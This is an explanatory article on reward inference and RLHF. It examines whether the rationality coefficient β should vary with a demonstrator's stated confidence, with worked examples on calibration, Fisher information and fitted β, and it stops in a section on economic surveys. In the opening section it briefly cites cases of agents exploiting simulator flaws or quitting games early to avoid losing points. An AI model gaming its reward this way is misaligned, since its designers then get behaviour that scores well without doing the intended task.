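# Should reward inference weight human demonstrations by the demonstrator's confidence?

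## Reward inference, the rationality coefficient and confidence

Reward inference means estimating what a person wants from what they do. Roboticists use it to teach machines tasks that are easy to demonstrate but hard to specify. AI developers use a version of it, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to train chatbots on people's judgments of which answer is better. Every such method has to allow for human error, and most do so with a single number, the rationality coefficient, which sets how reliably the modelled person picks better options. People also feel more confident in some choices than in others, and they can often say so. Whether the coefficient should rise and fall with that confidence is a question for machine learning, economics and the psychology of judgment.

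### A shopkeeper and a delivery robot

Suppose a shopkeeper buys a robot to carry parcels to a customer on the far side of a park. The robot can take a paved path or a shorter route across the flower beds. A reward function assigns a number to each complete route (called a trajectory in the technical literature), with higher numbers for routes the shopkeeper prefers. It might subtract a little for each minute and a lot for each metre of flower bed. The shopkeeper has some such ranking in mind but would struggle to write it as a formula, and formulas written by hand have often gone wrong. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) collects cases in which software agents exploited flaws in a simulator to score points, or quit a game early to avoid losing points.

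The shopkeeper can teach the robot by steering it along the paved path. This is a demonstration, a sequence of actions that shows how a task should be done. The shopkeeper can also give a comparison by tapping the better of two routes the robot displays on a screen. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat both as choices from a set of options. The set is explicit in a comparison, where it contains the two routes on the screen, and implicit in a demonstration, where it contains every route the shopkeeper could have steered. A demonstration usually carries more information, because the shopkeeper chose that route over many alternatives at once, but the observer has to guess what the alternatives were and may guess wrongly. In the paper's example, a robot crosses a room that has a rug. A comparison between two paths that both reach the goal teaches the robot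 about the rug but nothing about the goal, whereas a demonstration also rules out any reward function on which reaching the goal is bad.

### The Boltzmann-rational model

To learn from choices that may be mistaken, the observer needs a probability for each choice. The standard assumption, the Boltzmann-rational model, is that a person picks option c with probability

P(c) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′)),

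where r(c) is the reward of c, the sum runs over all the options, and β is the rationality coefficient. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, however bad. As β goes to infinity the person always picks the best one. With only two options the formula depends on the reward gap Δ, the difference in reward between the chosen option and its alternative, and reduces to 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ)). If the paved path is better by one unit, the shopkeeper picks it 50% of the time at β = 0, 73% at β = 1 and 95% at β = 3. Mistakes are common between near-equals and rare where the gap is wide.

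β and Δ enter the formula only as a product, so doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that β cannot be estimated from choices alone, and that a researcher who wants to estimate it needs a task whose reward is already known. Otherwise, researchers commonly leave β out of the formula, which is the same as setting it to 1.

The robot then uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs from the shopkeeper's choices. Suppose it starts with two hypotheses, each with a probability of one half. If the shopkeeper cares about the flowers, the paved path is better by one unit; if the shopkeeper cares only about speed, the shortcut is better by one unit. The shopkeeper taps the paved path. The robot multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of that tap under it, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Its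 belief in the flower hypothesis rises from 50% to 73% at β = 1 and to 95% at β = 3, but stays at 50% at β = 0. In this symmetrical case, each tap on the paved path multiplies the odds of the flower hypothesis by exp(β), so one tap at β = 3 shifts the robot's belief as far as three taps at β = 1. Because a higher coefficient makes a choice count for more, a demonstrator's confidence could enter the calculation through β.

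### Where the coefficient came from

The formula predates its use in robotics. In *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959), the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that the relative odds of picking one option over another do not depend on what other options are available. Adding a third route, for example, should not change the odds between the paved path and the shortcut. It follows that each option's probability equals its strength divided by the sum of all the strengths, which Decision Science News describes as the ratio rule. Setting each strength to exp(β r(c)) gives the Boltzmann-rational model. The economist Daniel McFadden, looking back in Access Magazine, credits Luce, Thurstone and Marschak as the basis for his multinomial logit model of how people choose among discrete alternatives, which has the same form. Economists call β the scale parameter. They assume that a person perceives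 each option's value with a random error and picks whichever looks best, so a large β means the errors are small relative to the rewards.

In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir applied this model of choice to reward inference from demonstrations, which is usually called inverse reinforcement learning. Behaviour seldom singles out one reward, as they illustrated with a four-state example in which three reward functions, each placing high value on a different state, all explain the same behaviour. They therefore computed a probability for every candidate reward, and made the likelihood of an action grow exponentially with the best total reward that could follow from it. The multiplier in the exponent, α, represented the observer's "degree of confidence" in the expert's ability to choose well. For simplicity, they fixed α in advance instead of inferring it.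 Their simulated experts were deliberately imperfect. One stopped learning before it reached the best policy, and another looked only a limited number of steps ahead. The method still recovered rewards closer to the truth than an earlier algorithm did.

Jeon and colleagues justify the Boltzmann model without relying on random errors of perception. They start from Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, settling for an option that is good enough. If a person's average reward falls short of the best available by ε, many patterns of choice could produce that average. The pattern that adds no further assumptions is the one with maximum entropy, meaning the most spread-out distribution that still meets the constraint. This is the Boltzmann distribution, with exactly one β for each ε, and β falls as ε grows. For two routes worth 1 and 0, an average shortfall of 0.27 corresponds to β = 1 and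 a shortfall of 0.05 to β = 3. A person who does worse than random choice has a negative β. On this account, β summarizes how much reward a person tends to lose, and a report of confidence is relevant to β only insofar as it helps predict that loss.

β can also be interpreted in terms of effort. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a result of Ortega and Braun in which β represents the energy an initially indifferent agent can spend on finding out which actions are good. β would then depend on the occasion as much as on the person, since the same shopkeeper thinks harder on some days than on others.

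Recent papers use this formalism. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) says that standard practice treats β as a fixed parameter for the overall noisiness of feedback. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies the same choice rule to demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that most Bayesian methods still leave the designer to choose β, and its gridworld tests suggest that a guess slightly too low does less harm than one too high.

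### Whose confidence, and in what

In Ramachandran and Amir's model, "confidence" means how far the observer trusts the expert. This is easily confused with the expert's own confidence, which the model doesn't include. The two can differ completely. For example, a new courier may be certain of a bad route, while a veteran may worry about every route despite choosing excellent ones. Weighting demonstrations by the demonstrator's confidence lets the person's self-assessment inform the observer's trust. Doing so requires evidence that self-assessment predicts how well the person chooses.

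It also matters what the person is sure of. The shopkeeper may be unsure of the goal, for instance whether the customer minds a late parcel more than the park-keeper minds flattened tulips. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) models such a person as acting, with Boltzmann noise, on an estimate of the reward that approaches the true one over time. It keeps the estimate separate from the noise because Boltzmann rationality describes a failure to optimise and does not model learning. Someone with a mistaken estimate can follow it very consistently. The shopkeeper may also be unsure or mistaken about the facts. A shopkeeper who wrongly believes the park gate closes at five will send the robot the long way round every evening, and the observer may mistake the detour for a preference.

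Doubt about the plan is another kind of doubt. Cundy and Filan give the example of someone crossing a city who chooses between a taxi and walking, because those have worked before, and never thinks of borrowing a friend's bicycle, which might be quickest. The traveller could be quite sure that the taxi beats walking and still miss the best option, and a naive observer would conclude that they enjoy sitting in taxis. When Cundy and Filan built this kind of planning into their model, it predicted the goals of people playing Wikispeedia, a game of navigating between Wikipedia articles, considerably better than standard Bayesian inference did. The last kind is doubt about execution, as when the shopkeeper knows the route but fumbles the joystick.

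Slips of the hand and hurried planning resemble the scattered errors that β describes. False beliefs and mistaken goals push every demonstration in the same direction, so a lower β only makes the observer learn the wrong lesson more slowly. The observer cannot tell from a bare "70% sure" which of these the person had in mind. Reliability can also vary within one demonstration. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) replaces the single coefficient with one value for each feature of the task, on the grounds that people attend to some features and neglect others. When its robot asks the person for another demonstration that attends to a neglected feature, the method assigns a high value to that feature and low values to the rest. A shopkeeper's demonstration, for example, might warrant a high β for flower beds and a low one for noise.

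### Calibration and resolution

Stated confidence is how sure a person says they are of a choice or demonstration. In a typical example from Double (2025), *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false*, participants judged which of two boxes held more dots, and after each judgment moved a six-point slider between "Guessing" and "Certain". Inferred confidence is an observer's estimate based on timing, movement, gaze or similar signs. The observer doesn't have to ask the person, but a pause before a choice may come from doubt or from an interruption, such as a ringing phone.

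Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, treat confidence as the probability that one's own judgment is correct. The advantage of a probability is that a researcher can check it. A "4" on a rating scale means little outside its experiment, whereas a person who says 0.7 should be right about seven times in ten. Calibration is this agreement between average confidence and the share of answers that are right. Resolution is how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. (Usage varies: Double measures resolution by a rank correlation between confidence and accuracy.)

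Fleming and Lau illustrate the difference with an invented quiz-taker, whose figures can also be applied to choices between routes. Suppose Ana and Ben each make 100 choices between two routes in a known-reward task, where the experimenter has told them the reward, so each choice has a right answer. Each is right 60 times. Ana always reports 90% confidence when she is right and 80% when she is wrong. Ben reports 60% every time.

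| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Share of choices right | 60% | 60% |
| Average stated confidence | 86% | 60% |
| Calibration error | 0.262 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0.24 | 0 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.262 | 0.24 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 for right and 0 for wrong. It equals the variance of the outcomes (0.24 for both of them) plus the calibration error minus the resolution. The calibration error is the average, over all choices, of the squared difference between the stated confidence and the share of choices that were right at that confidence level. Resolution is the average, also over all choices, of the squared difference between the share right at each level and the share right overall.

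Ben gets the better score, but his reports are useless for telling his good choices from his bad ones. Ana is badly overconfident, as people typically are in such studies, but her reports separate her good choices from her bad ones perfectly for anyone who has learned how she uses the scale. For setting β choice by choice, resolution is harder to obtain than calibration, because an observer who has some choices with known answers can correct poor calibration by relabelling the scale, but cannot recover a distinction that Ben did not make. Ordinary reward inference lacks those known answers, because the observer is still trying to find the reward.

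### Three policies

An observer who hears how sure a demonstrator is can ignore the report and use one β for all choices. This is the usual practice, and some evidence supports it. Kaufmann and colleagues note that Stiennon and colleagues, who trained language models to summarise text, found that discarding low-confidence samples generally did not help their reward model. Discarding samples is cruder than reweighting them, so this finding does not establish whether reweighting would help.

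A second policy sets β from the reported confidence. The formalism allows this, since Jeon and colleagues combine several pieces of feedback by multiplying their likelihoods and allow each piece its own coefficient, βᵢ. The designer only has to choose a rule by which βᵢ rises with confidence. Any such rule gives all of Ben's choices the same coefficient. For Ana, a rule that takes her numbers at face value and makes βᵢ proportional to the log-odds of being right gives each wrong choice about 63% of the coefficient of a right one. That is better than weighting them equally, but it makes poor use of her reports, which separate right choices from wrong ones without error. The rule also assumes that low confidence reflects a noisy chooser, when it may reflect two routes that are nearly equally good.

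The observer can instead treat the report as one more noisy observation. If s is the stated confidence, the probability of seeing both the choice and the report is

P(c, s | r, β) = P(c | r, β) × P(s | c, r, β),

and the observer updates its beliefs about the reward and about β together. The second factor describes how this person's reports come about. With enough known-reward choices to learn from, the observer would discover that Ana's "80%" marks a mistake and would count those choices as evidence against the route she took. It would also discover that Ben's "60%" carries no news. The other two policies are limiting cases of this one: if reports are unrelated to everything else the second factor drops out, and if they reveal β exactly the observer can simply read it off. The price is a model of how people report confidence, and with only a handful of reports from a given person, most of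 that model has to come from what is known about people in general.

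## How the assumed rationality changes the inferred reward

A rule that turns confidence into β determines how much each choice counts. With two routes and two hypotheses, the arithmetic is short enough to do by hand.

### A vote weighted by β

Suppose the robot asks four of the shopkeeper's staff to choose between a safe route along the paved path and a fast route across the flower beds. All four choose according to the same reward, and the robot considers two hypotheses about it: either the safe route is better by one unit, or the fast route is. As with the shopkeeper's taps, each choice of the safe route multiplies the odds in favor of that route by exp(β). This adds β to the log-odds, while each choice of the fast route subtracts β. If the robot starts from even odds, its inference is therefore a vote in which each person's choice has weight β.

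Three people with β = 0.5 choose the safe route and one person with β = 2 chooses the fast one. Adding up the β values gives the safe route 1.5 and the fast route 2, so the robot assigns probability 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5)) = 0.62 to the fast route being better. If the robot instead assumed β = 1 for everyone, the same four choices would put the safe route ahead by 2, with probability 0.88 of being better.

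If the four coefficients are right, a robot that follows the weighted vote always chooses the fourth person's route, because that person's coefficient of 2 exceeds the others' combined 1.5. It finds the better route 88% of the time, compared with 77% for a robot that counts heads and tosses a coin for ties. This gain comes only from the differences between people's coefficients. When everyone has the same β, its value changes how sure the robot is but not which route it chooses.

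In most real tasks the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as minutes of travel and metres of flower bed, and the robot has to estimate the weights. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, derived that each demonstrator's contribution to an update of the estimate is β times the difference between the features of their demonstrations and the features the model predicts for them. For the same difference, someone with β = 2 contributes four times as much as someone with β = 0.5. But β also changes the model's predictions, so the comparison with a vote is exact only in the symmetrical case above.

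### Fitting β on known-reward tasks

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek et al., 2022) tested whether β matters enough in practice to be worth measuring. A simulated person moved through a 10-by-10 grid of tiles in four colours towards a goal in one corner. The reward gave each colour a value, and the robot inferred the four values from demonstrations, comparisons or emergency stops, in which the person halts the robot partway along its planned path.

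To fit β, the researchers gave the simulated person four rewards and collected five pieces of feedback on each. Because they knew the rewards, they could find the β that made those 20 responses most probable. The robot then received five pieces of feedback about an unknown reward and used Bayes' rule to assign probabilities to 1,000 candidates. The researchers ran this with the fitted β, the common default of 1, and the true β. They scored each by its regret, where 0 means the robot acts as well as if it knew the reward and 1 means it does no better than acting at random.

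When the simulated person was very noisy, the fitted β led to much lower regret than the default and did about as well as the true value. Twenty responses were enough to estimate β with an average error of about 0.05.

Real people also err in systematic ways, so the researchers repeated the test with three biases. A myopic person gave too little weight to later rewards, a person with extremal bias attended only to the most intense moments, and an optimist overestimated the chance of good outcomes. Fitting β reduced regret for myopia and extremal bias. With both biases at once, regret was 0.37 under the default, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 with an exact model of the biases. Fitting β did not help with optimism, because the β that best described an optimist varied widely from one reward to another, so a value learned on the known-reward tasks did not carry over. In the most extreme cases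 of myopia and optimism, all the candidate rewards explained the behaviour about equally well, so no choice of β could have identified the right one.

The researchers then recruited seven people, aged 21 to 58. Each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards shown on screen. To make the demonstrations hard, the researchers had the grid advance six steps a second and the marker keep moving in its last direction if the person pressed no key. The comparisons were easy because they had no time limit and came with a count of each path's steps on each colour. For each reward, the researchers fitted β on the other four. Fitting β improved inference from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no clear difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), where people were close to perfect. Fitting helped most when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001).

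The study had only seven participants, and its error bars treat the 35 trials as independent observations although each person supplied five of them. If the significance tests did the same, the p-values are too low. The participants also pursued rewards that the researchers had assigned, which may be easier or harder than expressing their own preferences. Still, the results support an assumption that any confidence-based rule needs, that a more accurate β yields a more accurate reward. They don't show whether confidence can supply a more accurate β, because nobody asked the participants how sure they were.

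### Why overestimating β did more harm

In the simulations, the default β of 1 did badly when the true β was lower but added little regret when the true β was higher. With myopic demonstrators, lowering the default to 0.5 brought the results closer to those from the fitted β, and raising it to 5 made them worse. Ghosal and colleagues conclude that a designer who cannot estimate β well should err on the low side.

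For example, suppose the safe route is better by three units, but the shopkeeper is so distracted that β is only 0.135, which means the shopkeeper picks the safe route 60% of the time. The robot sees ten choices, six safe and four fast. It compares the true hypothesis with one rival, that the fast route is better by half a unit.

| β the robot assumes | Its belief in the true hypothesis |
|---|---|
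| 0.02 | 52% |
| 0.135 (correct) | 57% |
| 0.5 | 32% |
| 1 | 1% |

At an assumed β of 1, someone who prefers the safe route by three units should take the fast one less than 5% of the time. Taking it four times in ten would then be very unlikely, so the robot rejects the true reward in favor of one under which inconsistent choices are more likely. If the assumed β is far too low, the robot stays undecided until it gets more feedback. If it is too high, more feedback makes the error worse, because every further ten choices like these multiply the odds against the true reward by 115.

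Kaufmann and colleagues report that early work on learning from comparisons partly guarded against this by assuming that the person answers at random 10% of the time, which limits how much any one slip can count. In the example, this assumption would lower the robot's belief in the wrong hypothesis from 99% to 92%. They also cite a theoretical result by Skalse and Abate that inference assuming perfect choice is not robust to any error in the model of the person, while inference using the Boltzmann model is robust to a fairly wide range of errors.

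Ghosal and colleagues explain the asymmetry with three propositions, all of which need some repair. Proposition 1 states that if the person chooses optimally, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate whatever β the robot assumes, meaning that no other reward makes the observed choice more probable. The printed proof maximises exp(β r(c)) over rewards but omits the normalising sum in the denominator. The claim fails once the sum is restored. Suppose the safe route is truly better by one unit and the person picks it. At β = 1, the true reward gives that choice a probability of 0.73, but a reward that makes the safe route better by two units gives it 0.88. The claim still fails if the overall size of the reward is held fixed, as it was in the experiments. Suppose the shopkeeper's reward puts a weight of 0.6 on flowers and 0.8 on quiet, and the two routes differ only in flowers. A weight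 vector of the same length, with 1 on flowers and 0 on quiet, makes the choice more probable.

Under the true reward, an optimal choice is still always at least as probable as it would be if the demonstrator chose at random, and its probability never falls as the assumed β rises. When two hypotheses have equal and opposite gaps, as in the vote, optimal choices favor the true one at every positive β. If rewards can be any size, multiplying the true reward by a large enough number brings the probability of a uniquely best choice as close to 1 as desired. Optimal choices can therefore mislead the robot about the size of the true reward, but some multiple of the true reward always fits them about as well as any reward can.

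Proposition 2 states that the robot grows more confident as the assumed β rises. This holds when two hypotheses differ on which of two routes is better, but fails when they differ only on how much better it is. Suppose that the safe route is better by either one unit or three, and the person picks it. The robot's belief in the larger gap is 50% at β = 0, rises to 57% at β = 1 and returns to 50% as β goes to infinity, because a perfect chooser would take the safe route either way. The paper's own formula for the limit implies this return to 50%. Assuming a very high β therefore makes the robot more certain about which option is best, but prevents it from learning from the choice how much better that option is.

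The proof of Proposition 3 shows that, if the person makes a mistake, an upper limit on the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. The proposition states this of the likelihood itself, which can rise first when there are three routes. If the chosen route is 0.1 units worse than the best and the third route is 5 units worse, the probability of the chosen route goes from 33% at β = 0 to 47% at β = 1 before dropping to 27% at β = 10. The likelihood still falls towards zero eventually because of the upper limit, and this is the part of the theory that best explains the harm. With two routes, a single one-unit mistake has a probability of 27% under the true reward at β = 1 and 0.7% at β = 5.

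The advice to err low has limits. When the default was too low, regret barely changed, but the inferred values of the four colours were further from the true ones. That would matter to anyone who wanted to know the reward itself as well as the best route.

The advice also concerns the level of β for one person at a time. The vote shows that weighting people against each other is different. If the fourth person is reliable but the robot treats them as no better than the other three, its accuracy drops from 88% to 77%. If the fourth person is no better than the others but the robot assigns them β = 2, its accuracy drops from 68% to 62%. In this example, underrating a reliable person lowers accuracy more than overrating an ordinary one.

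### When comparisons beat demonstrations

Ghosal and colleagues found that the usual advantage of demonstrations over comparisons depends on β. They calculated how much they could expect one more response of each kind to narrow the robot's beliefs, assuming the same β for all kinds. Demonstrations were the most informative when the person was highly rational, but comparisons did better when the person was noisy.

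To see why, suppose the park also has eight detours, each worth 0 whether the customer cares about flowers or speed. The safe and fast routes are worth 1 and −1 if she cares about flowers, and the reverse if she cares about speed. A shopkeeper with β = 3 who steers the robot freely will take the safe or fast route 72% of the time. A shopkeeper with β = 0.5 will do so only 22% of the time, and the other demonstrations will be detours, which teach the robot nothing. A comparison between the safe and fast routes leaves out the detours, so every answer is informative.

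Comparisons have their own weakness, because the robot must already know what to ask about. If the shopkeeper might care about any of ten things, a question about flowers will usually miss what matters, whereas an unconstrained demonstration lets the shopkeeper show it. In a worked example with both effects, the researchers found that the advantage shifted from comparisons to demonstrations at around β = 1.

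The assumed rationality, β, affects both which questions a robot asks and how it interprets the answers. In one simulation, the person was very reliable at comparisons (β = 10) but poor at demonstrations (β = 0.1). Assuming β = 1 for both made the robot undervalue comparisons, and correcting β when choosing the questions was particularly important. In another, the robot assumed β = 10 for every kind of feedback when the true values were 1 or less, and correcting β when interpreting the answers mattered more. When a demonstrator seems unsure, asking for a well-chosen comparison may therefore help more than discounting the demonstration.

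### β and the size of the reward

Known-reward tasks are useful because ordinary choices reveal only the product of β and the reward gap. Suppose the shopkeeper takes the safe route three times out of four. The log-odds of that choice are 1.1, so the gap is 1.1 if β = 1 and 2.2 if β = 0.5. Observing more choices between the two routes can't determine which is correct. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025), which infers what players in competitive games are trying to achieve, points out that a wrong assumption about how random the players are systematically biases the size of the recovered rewards.

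A demonstration weight multiplies one demonstration's contribution to the training objective. Halving the weight of the shopkeeper's choices leaves the inferred gap at 1.1 but makes the robot's estimate less certain, whereas halving β doubles the inferred gap. The two adjustments have the same effect in the symmetrical vote, where the sizes of the gaps are fixed in advance, but not in general.

For a single person, the ambiguity is often harmless. Doubling every reward doesn't change which route is best, or trade-offs such as how many minutes a metre of flower bed is worth. The scale matters once the reward is combined with something in fixed units, such as another person's reward, the cost of charging the battery, or a prior belief about how large rewards can be. In the gridworlds, Ghosal and colleagues considered only rewards of a fixed overall size, so the robot could not compensate for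 a wrong β by scaling the reward up or down. This helps to explain why a wrong default did damage there.

Outside information, such as known payments, can fix the scale. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) attaches such payments to the options. If an extra euro for taking the safe route raises the share of people who take it from 50% to 73%, then β is 1 per euro. Any percentage error in the estimate of β carries over to the inferred preferences.

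If two people share a reward and one picks the better route 73% of the time while the other picks it 95% of the time, the second person's coefficient is three times the first's, whatever the reward gap between the routes. The workshop paper *Relatively Rational* uses this to recover the ratios between people's coefficients without any known-reward tasks. These ratios are enough to decide who wins a weighted vote, but not how sure the robot should be of the result. The method depends on the reward being the same for everyone. If one colleague cares twice as much about flowers as another, the first colleague's choices will look twice as reliable.

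Knowing the scale does not remove every ambiguity. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, gives the example of someone who appears to prefer staying at home but stays because they have children to look after or no usable transport.

### One coefficient per person or per question

Recent methods let β vary without asking people how sure they are. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, estimate one β for each crowdworker, from −1 for someone who systematically picks the worse option to 1 for a good annotator. Their algorithm alternates between estimating the rewards given the current β values and raising the β of workers whose choices agree with those rewards. It therefore measures reliability as agreement with a consensus that the other workers helped to form. In the route example,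 the four choices alone would give such a method no basis for favouring the lone dissenter. It would need the dissenter's record on other questions. Because β can be negative, reversing the sign of every reward and every β leaves the fit unchanged, so the method also has to assume, roughly, that most workers mean well.

The gains on real data were small. In a task where 4,091 workers judged which of two faces was older, modelling reliability raised accuracy from 79.0% to 79.2%. The people who compiled that dataset had already removed workers who failed easy test questions, so the method had less to correct. On a smaller set of judgments about reading difficulty, accuracy rose from 68.0% to 69.6%, and an older method that also models reliability reached 70.0%. The advantage grew when the researchers added artificial spammers, up to 44% of the workforce. Methods that ignored reliability then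 became much less accurate, while the new method remained among the most accurate. Estimating β for each person seems to help when people differ greatly in reliability and each has answered enough questions to reveal it.

In *TRAIL-IRL*, Zhu, Fang and Zheng (2026) separate preferences from randomness without labels for which group each trajectory belongs to. They group trajectories by reward and, independently, by temperature, which is 1/β. They prove that sufficiently long trajectories can identify both, provided that the environment is known, the rewards are centred and scaled to a standard size, and some further conditions hold. Scaling the rewards resolves the ambiguity between reward size and temperature only by convention, because the data cannot show that two groups care equally strongly.

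Zhu and colleagues applied the method to 140 autumn migrations by 79 white storks. A statistical criterion that penalises complexity favoured four rewards and three temperatures over models with a single temperature. Birds with a high inferred temperature flew less directly but tended to be farther ahead on the route. The researchers consider this consistent with earlier findings that leading birds explore for rising air and the others follow. If so, a low β (high temperature) marks useful exploration here, and an observer who treated it as error would discount the birds that the others follow.

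A single β per person may still be too coarse. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey from a statistical perspective, points out that the same annotator may be reliable on some prompts and much less so on others. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) makes β a function of the context and estimates it together with the reward, which is a harder problem. The scale ambiguity is also worse here. If people split evenly on a question, they may be bad at judging it or the two answers may be equally good. With a separate β for every question, choices alone cannot distinguish these cases, so the method has to restrict how β may vary or use other information.

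*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* sets β for each preference using a language model's estimate of how likely it is that a cognitive bias influenced that preference. The higher the estimate, the closer β is to 0. The method was tested on questions designed to provoke such biases, with labels constructed so that the biased answer won three times out of four. A chatbot trained with the variable β chose the correct answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before any training. With a fixed β, the figure was about 1.7%, whether β was 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1. The scale ambiguity explains why the fixed values gave such similar results, since a reward model can compensate for a common β by scaling its rewards up or down.

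The weighted vote also suggests that one correct label can outweigh three biased ones only if its β is more than three times theirs. When the researchers raised the ratio to five biased labels for each correct one, accuracy fell to 53.5%, still far above the fixed-β result.

The size of the improvement depended on the quality of the outside information. The method improved results by over 80 percentage points for biases that the language model detected with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most one point for biases it detected with less than 55% accuracy, which is little better than guessing.

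## What stated certainty reveals about noise in choices

The simplest source of outside information about β is the demonstrator. After each choice, the robot could show a slider and ask how sure the person is. But people may feel sure because they choose carefully or because the choice is easy, and certainty that comes from an easy choice doesn't help estimate β.

### Two reasons for being sure

Ordinary choices reveal only the product βΔ, and even a perfectly calibrated confidence report reveals no more. If the shopkeeper reports a 95% chance of choosing the better of two routes, then βΔ, the log-odds of choosing it, is about 2.9. The shopkeeper could be an average chooser (β = 1) facing an easy choice (Δ = 2.9) or a precise chooser (β = 3) facing a harder one (Δ = 0.98). The robot can infer β from the report only if it already knows Δ, as in a task with known rewards.

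A designer who overlooks this can use the report in two ways that push the inferred reward in opposite directions. One is to treat it as a soft label, training the reward model to predict the reported percentage instead of a definite choice. With β fixed at 1, a report of 75% implies a reward gap of 1.1 and a report of 95% implies a gap of 2.9, so greater confidence makes the gap larger. The other is to raise β when the person sounds sure, which shrinks the gap inferred from the same choices. For example, if two people each take the safe route three times out of four, and the robot assumes β = 1 for the hesitant one and β = 2 for the confident one, it infers a gap of 1.1 for the hesitant person and 0.55 for the confident one.

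Setting β from the report can also count the gap twice, because the Boltzmann formula already makes choices more reliable when the gap is wide. Suppose the shopkeeper has β = 1 throughout and answers two questions many times. In one question the routes differ only in flower bed, with a gap of 1, and in the other they differ only in noise, with a gap of 3. The shopkeeper picks the better route 73% of the time in the flower question and 95% in the noise question, and reports both figures accurately. A robot that ignores the reports and assumes β = 1 recovers the correct gaps. A robot that sets β to the log-odds of each report uses 1 for flowers and 3 for noise. Dividing the log-odds of the choices by these values gives a gap of 1 in both cases, so the robot infers that flowers and noise matter equally, although noise matters three times as much.

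Confidence therefore helps set β only to the extent that it varies for reasons other than the gap. If the shopkeeper sounds unsure about a choice that should have been easy, distraction is a plausible explanation. But we would expect even a careful person to be unsure if the two routes were nearly equal.

### Why unsure choices can be the best data

Giving less weight to unsure choices looks prudent, but it can discard the choices that reveal most about the reward. Statisticians measure how much an observation narrows an estimate by its Fisher information. If the gap grows slightly, the log-probability of choosing the better route rises by β(1 − p) per unit, where p is the chance of choosing it, and the log-probability of choosing the worse route falls by βp. The information is the average of the squares of these changes, which is

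p × β²(1 − p)² + (1 − p) × β²p² = β²p(1 − p).

For a given β, a single choice carries about five times as much Fisher information about the reward gap between two routes at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.95. With β = 1, a hundred choices between equally good routes give an estimate of the gap with a standard error of 0.2. At p = 0.95, the same precision takes about 530 choices.

Someone who nearly always takes the safe route shows that this route is better but reveals little about how much better. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* proves a related limit. If an observer knows only that a person's average loss from bad choices shrinks to zero over time, the observer can work out which option is best but cannot in general recover the sizes of the rewards.

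Near-ties are especially useful for measuring trade-offs. If the shopkeeper is torn between crossing ten metres of flower bed and taking five minutes longer, then a minute's delay is about as bad as crossing two metres of flower bed. If the detour takes only one minute and the shopkeeper chooses it without hesitation, the robot learns only that crossing ten metres of flower bed is worse than a minute's delay.

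All this assumes that the person is unsure because the choice is close. The table compares four people who give one of two reports.

| Source of the confidence or doubt | β | Δ | Reported chance | Information about the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise chooser | 3 | 0.98 | 95% | 0.43 |
| Easy choice | 1 | 2.94 | 95% | 0.05 |
| Close choice | 1 | 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.25 |
| Careless chooser | 0.1 | 1 | 52.5% | 0.0025 |

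A choice made with a reported confidence of 52.5% can be one of the more informative in the table or almost worthless, a hundredfold difference. Giving less weight to unsure choices works well when the demonstrator is careless, but badly when the options are close in value.

Learning the size of the gap is also different from learning which route is better. After a hundred choices in the close case, the robot would still be unsure which route to take, but it would know that the difference hardly matters, whereas in the easy case it would know which route to take but could misjudge the gap by almost a unit either way. Sure choices are enough for a robot that only ever chooses between those two routes, but a robot that must handle new routes needs to know the trade-offs, which it can learn best from close choices.

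Survey designers pair options of similar value to make their designs more efficient. *Choice certainty and deliberative thinking in discrete choice experiments* (Regier, Sicsic and Watson, 2019) points out that such pairs make respondents less certain. An analyst who then gives more weight to the sure answers may lose some of that efficiency.

Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, reach a similar conclusion about people who are unsure of the facts. They consider decisions such as whether to quarantine someone who may be infected or convict someone who may be innocent. Almost any official would quarantine a traveller known to be infected, so that decision reveals nothing about how a particular official weighs a missed infection against a needless quarantine. If the official quarantines travellers with a 30% chance of infection but releases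 those with a 20% chance, they must consider a missed infection between 2.3 and 4 times as bad as a needless quarantine.

In their analysis, the number of decisions an observer needs is proportional to 1/(p_c ε), where ε is the error the observer will tolerate in estimating the official's threshold and p_c measures how common cases near that threshold are. If borderline cases become half as common, the observer needs twice as many decisions, and if every case is obvious, no number of decisions is enough.

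This result concerns an observer who knows the probability of infection and an official who makes no random errors. An official can be unsure whether a traveller is infected but quite sure that quarantine is the right decision. The result therefore supports seeking out borderline cases, but it does not show that we can identify them by a person's self-doubt.

### Certainty questions in economic surveys

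Economists have tested whether stated certainty tracks the scale parameter, their name for β. They use surveys to value things without a market price, such as flood protection or cleaner air. In a contingent valuation survey, respondents say whether they would pay a given amount. In a choice experiment, they pick from a few options that differ in price and other features. Many of these surveys then ask respondents how certain they are of their answers.

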